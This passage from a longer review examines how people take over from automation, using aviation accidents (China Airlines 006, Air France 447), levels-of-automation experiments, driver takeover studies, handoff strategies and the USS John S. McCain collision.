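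She supported this with other people's experiments and a few industry examples, so the paper is better as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a measure of how much harm they do. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) returns to the list and uses case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

### The co-pilot who would have mentioned it

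Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990) that automation causes trouble because it gives people too little feedback, and that critics were wrong to blame the amount of automation.

He asked readers to imagine two captains, one who turns the aircraft over to the autopilot and one who turns it over to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both arrangements are automatic. If something begins to pull the aircraft to one side, the autopilot corrects for it, and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

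A pilot's report from 1987 shows how a crew member's remark can help reveal a problem that automation has masked. At 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that one fuel tank was draining although no engine was drawing on it, and he did not know why. His remark led the captain to look around, and he saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, which had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the difference. Anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turning, but it moved slowly and nobody had been looking at it.

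People do not always speak up either, as another of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the first officer told the captain that they were too low and received no answer. The captain, who was also the president of the airline, seldom answered, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated or perhaps already dead. United Airlines had earlier tested this situation in a simulator by having captains feign incapacitation during the approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman took the Cape Cod crash as proof that feedback can fail without automation. The crash also shows that his talkative first officer is an ideal that many real crews do not match.

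Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the right kind of feedback. He wanted a continual, natural flow of remarks like those of a good crew, and he ruled out adding more alarms, each with its own threshold. Until machines could provide that kind of feedback, he thought it might be better to make them less capable. Many years later, he repeated in writing about self-driving cars that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because the people supervising it come to expect it to work.

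The feedback Norman recommends would have kept the captain's picture of the aircraft up to date, but it would not have kept him in practice, which was Bainbridge's concern. Two airline accidents show how much feedback and practice can matter.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. Its outer right engine, number 4, failed to speed up when the automatic throttle called for more power. With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. Pilots correct this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. The autopilot could use only the roll controls on the wings, which it worked by turning the pilots' control wheel up to a limit of about 23 degrees.

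NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorder.

| Time | Position of the control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
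| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then back to centre within seconds | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the control wheel moved steadily to the left while the aircraft hardly tilted, so a pilot watching only the bank angle would have seen nothing unusual. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll.

The crew knew about the engine trouble and the falling speed, so Norman is only partly right to count them among those who did not know that a problem was developing. The flight engineer saw that the number 4 engine was not responding, moved its throttle by hand and told the captain that it had flamed out. The first officer saw the speed falling and reported it. The captain told the flight engineer to try to restart the engine, although a restart was unlikely to work above 30,000 feet. But nobody remarked on how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level.

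An alert triggered when the wheel had turned to half the autopilot's limit would have sounded before 10:13:10, at least half a minute before the autopilot could correct no further and at least 100 seconds before the aircraft banked to 64 degrees. Such an alert would be easy to build and would rarely give false alarms in cruise, because the wheel normally stays near the centre.

The captain switched the autopilot off because he wanted to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within three or four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, and the handoff had removed the correction opposing the roll. The aircraft entered cloud and rolled onto its back. The captain and first officer saw the horizon spin on their instruments and thought the instruments had failed. The aircraft lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control only after the aircraft left the cloud at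 about 11,000 feet and he could see the real horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and parts of the tail broke off.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The NTSB thus faults the captain, while Norman faults the autopilot's design. The record also supports a third explanation, closer to Bainbridge's. Boeing's training manual called for using the rudder first in any engine failure, and the captain did not use it at all before he lost control. He was also nearly ten hours into the flight, at past two in the morning Taipei time, and had slept for about two hours in the crew bunk. An alert about the wheel would have shown him that something needed correcting, but it would not have made him use the rudder.

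The account of what the crew said to one another comes from their own recollections, because the cockpit recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and had recorded over the accident by the time they landed.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Just after 02:00 UTC, it was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, approaching storms. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

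The flight was long enough to need three pilots so that each could rest. Shortly before his own rest, the captain woke the second co-pilot to take his place. He stayed while the co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, briefed the newcomer on the turbulence and cloud ahead, and then he left. The newcomer, who took the captain's seat, had 6,547 flying hours. The pilot flying had 2,936, yet the BEA lists him as the captain's relief. According to FlightGlobal, the captain never stated who was in charge and only implied that it was the pilot flying. Under Air France's normal procedure, whoever replaced the captain made the decisions, whether or not that pilot was at the controls. The BEA thought the captain's omission may have influenced how the two men worked together afterwards.

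Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected.

| Time | What the aircraft and its systems did | What the crew heard, did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60 | The pilot flying says that he has the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
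| 2:10:16 | The aircraft begins a steep climb | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds and the normal flight protections |
| 2:10:18 to 2:10:25 | The central display lists faults but shows no procedure to follow | The other pilot reads the messages out in no clear order |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is right again, at 223 knots | The other pilot has been asking the pilot flying to descend |
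| 2:10:47 | The guidance bars on the pilots' displays come back, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute | Neither pilot mentions the new setting |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | The other pilot is calling the captain. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| 2:11:42 | The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain comes back |
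| About 2:12:17 | The nose drops a little, the speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the stick, but that protection was gone after the disconnection. The other pilot read out the change, but the BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant and may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

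Unlike in the China Airlines case, the autopilot had not been masking a problem for minutes, and it gave up control openly. But the crew received a list of consequences and had to work out for themselves that the cause was wrong speed readings. The other pilot did so within 11 seconds, yet neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The crew also took over some hidden settings. The automatic thrust had reduced power seconds earlier to slow the aircraft, and the disconnection froze engine speed at 84%, when level flight needed about 95%. The guidance bars came back with a climb setting that nobody had deliberately chosen, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed them.

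In the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning, a chime for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds. On Eastern 401 the same kind of warning lasted half a second and nobody mentioned it. Here it lasted so long that the BEA thinks it may have masked the stall warning. The pilots never referred to the stall. The pilot flying said he had the impression they were going fast, and he may have mistaken the shaking of a stalled wing for a sign of excessive speed.

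The stall warning was most misleading after 2:11:42. The system discards its measurement of the wing's angle to the airflow when the measured speed is very low, so the warning stops in a deep enough stall. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. To a pilot who did not know this, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall.

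Norman's argument applies to the pilots here as well as to the machine. The pilot flying did not say what he was trying to do with the nose. On an A330 the two side-sticks do not move together, so the other pilot could not feel the inputs and had to infer them from the instruments. The other pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but did not name an altitude or a nose angle. At 2:11:37 he took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The BEA concluded that not sharing their intentions made the problem harder for the pilots to identify and resolve.

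Bainbridge's argument applies too. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous few months, but neither had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude. The margin between too slow and too fast is narrow in cruise, where pilots almost never fly without the autopilot.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control, and one added that he did not understand what was happening and that they had "tried everything". This was true, but they did not mention the lost speeds, the climb to 38,000 feet or the 54 seconds of stall warning. The aircraft was falling through roughly the height at which he had left it, so the altimeter did not help him. The stall warning, which he had probably heard on his way to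 the cockpit, had just stopped. The BEA thinks he would have had to question the co-pilots about the sequence of events, but urgency and the stress in their voices prevented it. A one-sentence handoff, "we lost the speeds, climbed, and have had a stall warning for a minute", would have pointed him to the stall.

By then it may have been too late. Within half a minute the angle of attack was about 40 degrees, and the BEA doubted that anyone but an exceptionally purposeful crew could have recovered. Some of its 41 recommendations covered how a captain hands over to a relief pilot.

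### Losing track of the mode

Pilots find mode changes hardest to follow, and the change in the guidance bars is an example. Autopilots work in modes, such as holding an altitude or keeping a set rate of climb, and the same control can do different things in different modes. Pilots cause some mode changes by what they select, and the system makes others by itself. A small line of text on the main display shows the current mode.

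In a 1997 paper, Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected Airbus A320 pilots' accounts of "automation surprises", cases in which the automation did something unexpected or failed to do what the pilot expected. They attributed these to a mismatch between people and machines, in which the automation could act on its own but gave little sign of what it was about to do, and pilots did not always know its rules well enough to predict it.

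Pilots' own accounts include only the surprises they noticed. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens therefore recorded where pilots looked. In their 2007 study, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator that included events chosen to challenge their understanding of the automation. The pilots watched basic flight readings such as speed and altitude far more than the automation's mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had taken effect, and often missed changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode line but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. In Endsley's terms, some failures were at level 1 (perceiving) and others at level 2 (understanding). A brighter mode line might help pilots perceive the mode but would do little to help them understand it.

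The scenario was deliberately hard, so the study shows that trained pilots can miss these changes but not how often they do so on ordinary flights. Figures from actual service are not much help. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) quotes one finding that 77% of the incidents in an American database of pilots' reports involved over-reliance on automation. It also quotes an analysis of 143 episodes from the same reporting system, in which over-reliance accounted for 2.77% of situation awareness errors. One figure is a share of incidents and the other a share of errors, but the gap is so wide that designers should not rely on either without checking how the researchers classified the reports.

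### Experiments on being out of the loop

Experiments can test whether automation makes people worse at taking over by comparing them with people who work unaided. Accidents don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows how the same crew would have done without the automation. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system to advise them, then made the system fail. Those who had relied on it took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than people who had worked unaided. They perceived the information equally well but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the switch from solving problems to checking the system's answers. Situation awareness fell less among people who kept more control.

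If so, a designer might keep people in the loop by giving them part of the job. Endsley and David Kaber divided control work into monitoring, thinking up options, choosing one and carrying it out, and defined ten levels of automation by who does each. Some of the levels are:

| Level | Thinks up options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
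| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* tested the levels of automation on 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them and lost points for those that got through. There were always too many boxes, so the students had to plan. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters stopped the game three times to ask SAGAT questions.

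Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan. They did worse when they and the computer thought up options together, probably because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that having the computer carry out the plan helped only while the computer was working. When it failed, students who had not been carrying out the plan themselves recovered worse.

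The situation awareness results do not fit this neatly. Awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer made the choices, so recovery depended on something besides awareness, perhaps on staying in practice. This supports Bainbridge's worry about skill more than the idea that awareness explains everything. However, the participants were students playing a simple game, and a minute of manual play after a failure is very different from recovering an aircraft from a stall.

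Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments, ranking the versions of the automation in each by how much of the work the machine did, and the results by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. More automation went with better routine performance and, less strongly, with lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed to begin where automation went from analysing information to selecting what to do. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

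Even if the trade-off is real, it does not follow that less automation is safer. Suppose that automation saves an amount g in every hour that it works and costs an extra amount L in every hour that it fails, and that it fails in a fraction f of hours. It is worth having if

(1 − f)g > fL, or f < g / (g + L)

If an hour of failure loses 999 times as much as an hour of normal operation gains, the automation is a net benefit as long as it fails in fewer than one hour in 1,000. But Bainbridge's argument implies that the loss per hour of failure grows as failures become rarer, because operators get out of practice. If failures become ten times rarer and operators handle each one ten times worse, the total loss from failures barely changes.

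### The case against the trade-off

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study operators of nuclear power plants and other complex processes, and their experience in realistic simulators did not match the models. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* replied to Kaber, who had conceded that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results but wanted to refine the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning proposed that the field consider dropping the levels.

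Jamieson and Skraaning's most telling objection is about who took part in the experiments. Only four of the 18 studies that Onnasch and colleagues combined had participants who were not students, and in one of those four the participants were military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning present the results of these four alongside their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room. The study had four levels of automation, which differed in how much of the operating procedures the computer carried out for the operators.

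The figures are rank correlations (Kendall's tau). A value of 1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. A dash means the table gives no result for that measure.

| Who took part | Routine performance | Performance after going back to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes, outside their expertise | −0.816 | – | 0 |
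| Serving military personnel in futuristic missions | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator | 0 | – | 1 |

The trade-off predicts positive numbers for routine performance and negative ones for the other two columns. Only the airline pilots' results fit this pattern. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation that other factors did not explain. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the models may predict how students do on tasks they can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence the models predict anything about skilled people in complex work.

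They add that practitioners have tried the levels and given them up. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had adopted policies based on strict levels of automation, then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the other systems in ways that do not fall into ordered levels. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Designers of nuclear control rooms had questions that the levels did not address, such as whether operators should deal with one automated agent or many, and whether exchanges with the automation should be private to one operator or heard by the whole crew. The last question matters for handoffs because, if only one operator receives what the automation reports, the others depend on that operator to pass it on.

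This is a strong argument against applying the laboratory results directly to a control room, but the table is weaker evidence against the trade-off itself. The trade-off concerns what happens when automation fails, and only the study of air traffic controllers has a figure for that. The zeros are also less informative than they look, because the method ranks two results differently only when their difference is statistically significant, so a small study of a real effect will often produce a zero. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. With three levels of automation, if two of the results are too close to rank, the correlation can't exceed 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.816, which is the size of the figure in the first row. A strong effect and a modest one can therefore give the same correlation.

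Jamieson and Skraaning published the nuclear study in full in 2020 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. They objected to the kind of automation it used and the way it assessed situation awareness, and said it lacked a proper measure of routine performance. They suggested that it may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and noted that the operators' own ratings gave the trade-off some support. They did not claim that the trade-off was proven for nuclear plants, and called for more research in such settings.

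### What would settle it

An experiment that could settle the question would use licensed operators in a realistic simulator, as Jamieson and Skraaning did. It would include both automation that selects actions and automation that only analyses information, since Onnasch and colleagues place the harm at the boundary between the two. The automation would fail without notice during the run, and the researchers would measure how well the crew recovered, as well as routine performance and situation awareness.

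The obstacle is the number of crews. Suppose that heavy automation worsens recovery by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation is the typical spread between crews. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% level of significance, a study that compares two separate groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

crews in each group, which for d = 0.5 is 63 crews, or 126 in all. A reactor typically has five or six crews, so the study would need all the crews of more than 20 reactors. If every crew could work under both conditions, and the differences within crews varied about as much as the crews themselves, 32 crews would do. But a failure surprises a crew fully only once. After the first one they will be watching for the next, and an experiment on watchful crews would miss the problem that Bainbridge described.

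Researchers could get around part of this problem by pooling results from the simulator training that crews already undergo, if plants agreed on a few standard failures and recorded recovery in the same way. They would also learn whether the automation's reports to crews, which Norman thought mattered most, change the result. If every crew's automation is equally silent, a study cannot separate the effect of handing work to a machine from the effect of getting no reports from it.

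## What a person needs in order to take over

A person who takes over from a machine needs enough time and an account of what has been happening. The time needed depends on what counts as taking over. A driver can grab the steering wheel two seconds after a warning but need half a minute to hold the lane steadily, and still not know about the lorry coming up behind. Designers who quote a single figure usually quote the time to grab the wheel, because it is the easiest to measure.

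### Responding, regaining control and understanding

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, until a takeover request alerts them to resume control. Researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although averages under different conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20.

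Regaining steady control takes longer. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. In their own experiment, 16 drivers sat in an automated car following a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph. The car gave them either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before handing over control, and they could not take over sooner. The jam then cleared, so they faced no emergency.

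Drivers averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute after the long notice, compared with 60.7 after the short one, though the gap had nearly closed by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues conclude that 50 seconds gave people time to take in the changed traffic and prepare to speed up. But speed is only an indirect measure of how well drivers understood the traffic. Drivers may speed up sooner because they have understood that the road is clear or because they have not checked their mirrors, and the eye-tracking data showed no reliable difference in how they searched the scene.

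Their steering results were odder. On half the drives, participants played Tetris on a tablet until the handoff, and afterwards they showed no clear wobble in the lane. Without the game, the same people took up to 25 seconds to steady their steering after the short notice. The game may have kept them alert, or the wobble without it may have come from drivers turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. A study of sixteen people is too small to decide between these explanations.

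In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) adapted the freeze-and-ask method to measure understanding. Thirty-four people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road. Their count of the cars stopped improving between 7 and 12 seconds, though Lu reports that some gains in awareness continued up to 20 seconds.

In a second experiment, some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and 32 people had to decide whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Even after nine seconds of watching, they chose correctly only 75% of the time when there was a hazard. When they had one second to look, the hazard also made them worse at indicating where the other cars were, because they did not look in the rear-view mirror. These people had nothing to do except watch, so a driver who is also putting down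 a tablet and finding the pedals would probably need longer.

On ships, the person taking over may be asleep two decks below. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer called them to the bridge. The researchers reason that, to the captain, a ship under someone else's control is already a kind of autonomous system. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. For the most stressful call of their careers, they recalled needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available.

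Based on the average, that seems to leave five minutes to act, but some captains were slower. Nine of the 47 put their emergency time at five minutes, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was ten minutes. These estimates are survey volunteers' recollections of frightening events, so they are better evidence of the scale (minutes, where drivers need seconds) than of any exact value.

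### Why the quickest response is not the safest measure

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over sooner when the situation is more urgent. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver had to act quickly. In an invented example, one car warns its driver 4 seconds before an obstacle and another warns 12 seconds before. Drivers of the first car brake after 2 seconds, and drivers of the second after 5. The first car has the shorter takeover time, but its drivers have only 2 seconds left when they brake, compared with 7 for drivers of the second.

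People can also take the controls before they understand the situation. Lu cites an experiment in which drivers quickly put their hands back on the wheel while their situation awareness was still impaired. The pilot flying Air France 447 announced almost at once that he had the controls, then pulled the nose up.

An average also hides the slowest people, who matter most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds and that the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then 2.8 seconds, but 8% of drivers take more than 5 seconds and 2% take more than 7. According to Lu, about 70% of experiments give drivers between 5 and 7 seconds. A designer who chose 5 seconds because it is well above the average would give one driver in twelve too little time.

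It is more useful to work backwards from the harm. The warning has to come early enough to cover

time to respond + time to understand + time for the remedy to work

The contents of the tank will be too hot in 20 minutes. If emptying it takes 12 minutes (an invented figure), the supervisor has 8 minutes to notice the alert, understand it and give the order. If she needs one minute to notice it and four to understand it, she has three to spare. If the alert had come only 15 minutes before the tank overheated, she would have had three minutes in total, too few to understand it even if she had acknowledged it immediately.

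### Asking people to look before asking them to act

A person can start paying attention without taking control. Lu calls starting to pay attention a monitoring transition and taking control a control transition, and tested whether an alert that triggers a monitoring transition makes the control transition safer.

Participants in a simulator played Angry Birds or Candy Crush while the car drove itself at 50 km/h. On one drive, a voice said "please monitor" 12 seconds before each pedestrian crossing, because a map can show where a crossing is long before a camera can detect anyone on it. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed 7 seconds later, which left 5 seconds before the car would hit them. On another drive, the car gave only the takeover request.

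With the monitoring request, drivers had their hands on the wheel 3 seconds sooner and braked 0.44 seconds sooner. At the braking force Lu assumes, braking that much sooner would lower the speed of any collision by about 13 km/h. Only one driver braked unnecessarily for an empty crossing in 114 approaches. Of the 38 participants included in the results, 31 preferred the version with the monitoring request.

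On a third drive, the car issued the monitoring request, pedestrians stepped out, and no takeover request came. The experimenters had told all the drivers that the takeover request would come only if the car detected the danger. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians while watching the road with their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had relied on the takeover request. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had the last time a takeover request came.

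Like the technician at the tank, the drivers took silence to mean that there was nothing to do. Lu suggests varying how often a takeover request follows a monitoring request, so that drivers stop waiting for the takeover request. It could also help to word the monitoring request so that drivers know they decide when to brake, for example "watch for pedestrians and brake if you see one" instead of "please monitor."

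### Who starts the handoff

Lu sorts handoffs in cars by whether they are necessary, who starts them and who is in control afterwards. A driver may switch the automation off because she enjoys driving or because she sees that it has missed something. The automation may also hand control to the driver or take it from her. Experiments on adaptive automation, which adjusts its share of the work as conditions change, have compared some of these handoffs.

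Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students keep two simulated reservoirs at the right level while they reset a warning bar and watched a set of gauges, which the computer could take over. Overall performance was best when the computer took over the gauges as soon as the student's work slipped and the student decided when to take them back. But the students then left the gauges automated much of the time and made more mode errors, pressing the gauge keys while the computer was doing that job. Mode errors were worst when the computer switched in both directions by itself.

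In a second experiment, the computer still decided when to switch but signalled the person to make the change, and the share of mode errors fell. Carrying out the switch seems to have helped people remember who was doing what.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested the same idea on 24 US Army aviators for the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop program: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a target centred and managing fuel. When a model estimated that the workload was too high, the program either took over a task by itself (a forced handoff) or lit a switch suggesting that the aviator hand it over (a voluntary one). It gave tasks back in the same way when the workload fell. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching,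 and in the other half the aviators saw only the switches.

The researchers froze the program to ask SAGAT questions. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Automation's state | Handoff | Perceiving | Understanding | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Hidden | Voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Visible | Forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
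| Visible | Voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Understanding was clearly better with voluntary handoffs, whichever display the aviators had. Some of this is because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a person who flipped the switches will remember that better. But someone taking over needs to know exactly that. Perceiving was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention away from the tasks.

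Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the automation's state by default, because they concluded that the visible panel raised workload and reduced anticipation. Their averages do not support this well. Anticipation was higher with the panel in both comparisons, and so was the aviators' measured efficiency at combining tasks. The aviators afterwards rated their workload between 60 and 62 out of 100 on average in every condition. Until someone reconciles the averages with the conclusions, designers have better reason to adopt the advice about voluntary handoffs than the advice about hidden displays.

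The forced condition also gave the aviators no way to switch a task themselves. The experiment therefore compared some control over handoffs with none, and did not test a machine that acts first but lets the person reverse it. Aviators with voluntary handoffs spent less time looking at the automated fuel task. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but the aviators could equally have been starting to fall out of the loop.

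A voluntary handoff also needs somebody who is awake and not overwhelmed. If the pilot has fainted, a machine that waits for consent will act too late. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies, with a clear explanation and a quick way to reverse them. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, reports that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew, but it found little research on how operators recover when the automation fails.

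### What to tell the person taking over

The captains in the ship survey rated the help they received in their most stressful call. Of the 37 who answered, 27 called the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. An officer can answer questions and, as Wróbel and colleagues point out, pass on non-standard information.

Emily Patterson and David Woods (2001) studied what such an account should contain by observing 16 shift changes in NASA's mission control during a 1996 space shuttle flight. The shuttle had developed a hydraulic leak during launch, so the controllers had an ongoing problem to pass from shift to shift. Patterson and Woods wanted to know how a controller on call at home could catch up quickly if NASA reduced the number of people in the room.

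They found that the updates depended heavily on what the incoming controller already knew. Someone who had worked on the leak the day before needed to hear only what had changed. When an update was missing, the next controller could be caught unprepared. This is a risk for any organisation that keeps its experts on call, because a short update that suits the next shift may be useless to someone who has not followed the process, and nobody will have time to give a longer one when the expert is called.

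Patterson and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff Strategies in Settings with High Consequences for Failure*, drew up 21 strategies and looked for them in mission control, Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found that 19 of the strategies were each used in at least one of these places. The table applies some of the strategies to the tank.

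| Strategy | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Talk face to face, and let the newcomer ask questions | The supervisor asks whether anyone has tried the standby pump |
| Let the newcomer look at the records first | She reads the last hour of temperatures and valve positions |
| Explain the plan and what would change it | The technician says at what temperature he would start emptying the tank |
| Have the newcomer repeat the main points | "Pump B has stopped, and we have twenty minutes" |
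| Avoid starting other actions during the update | Nobody opens a valve while the two are talking |
| Postpone the handoff if the process is unstable | The technician keeps the controls until the temperature is steady |
| Make it obvious to everyone who is responsible | The control-room board shows the supervisor's name |

The count is evidence that experienced people use these strategies, but it doesn't establish that they prevent accidents. Some of the strategies also conflict in an emergency. Postponing a handoff until the process is stable makes sense at a change of shift, but an alert usually summons the supervisor because the process has become unstable. She can still take charge of decisions while the technician keeps operating the valves.

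### USS John S. McCain, 21 August 2017

The American destroyer John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic when the captain saw that the helmsman was having difficulty controlling both steering and speed. At about 05:19, the captain ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the speed. The crew meant to transfer only the engine controls, but they also transferred steering without realising it.

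When steering changed consoles, the rudder returned to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to turn left. His wheel did nothing, and he reported that he had lost steering. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The second sailor had two throttles, one for each propeller shaft, and mistakenly thought they were linked, so he slowed only the left shaft. The uneven thrust swung the ship further to the left, into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. They collided at 05:24, and ten sailors died.

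The steering had worked throughout. The sailor who had control of it did not know, and the helmsman, who knew he had lost control, looked for a fault in the machinery. The crew eventually took control from a compartment at the stern, but they briefly turned the rudder to the left, which made matters worse.

The NTSB's 2019 report gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also faulted the bridge team for losing situation awareness, the kind of verdict Dekker objects to. Its findings about the controls explain more than that verdict does. The ship was being steered in a backup mode that let one console take control without any action at the other, and the touch-screen design made mistakes more likely. Some sailors on watch had come from another ship with a different steering system. The Navy later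 decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

The NTSB also concluded that changing the arrangement of the controls so close to other ships had raised the risk. The captain had a good reason for the change, since the helmsman was struggling, but the other ships were too close for the crew to recover from a minute's confusion.

### Control passes on acceptance

When two people share a set of controls, each may believe that the other is in control, so nobody steers, or each may believe that they are in control, so both steer. A handoff rule should make the first error almost impossible, because a ship that nobody is steering will not correct its own course.

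If control passes as soon as one person offers it, an offer the other doesn't hear leaves nobody at the controls, because the first person has let go. Passing control only once the first person hears the second accept aloud prevents this. If the offer goes unheard, the first person hears no acceptance, so he keeps the controls and knows he still has them.

The table uses invented figures to compare the rules over 1,000 handoffs. The second person misses the offer one time in ten, and the first person misses the acceptance one time in fifty.

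| Rule | Nobody in control | Both think they are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes on the offer | 100 | 0 |
| Control passes when the first person hears the acceptance | 0 | 18 |

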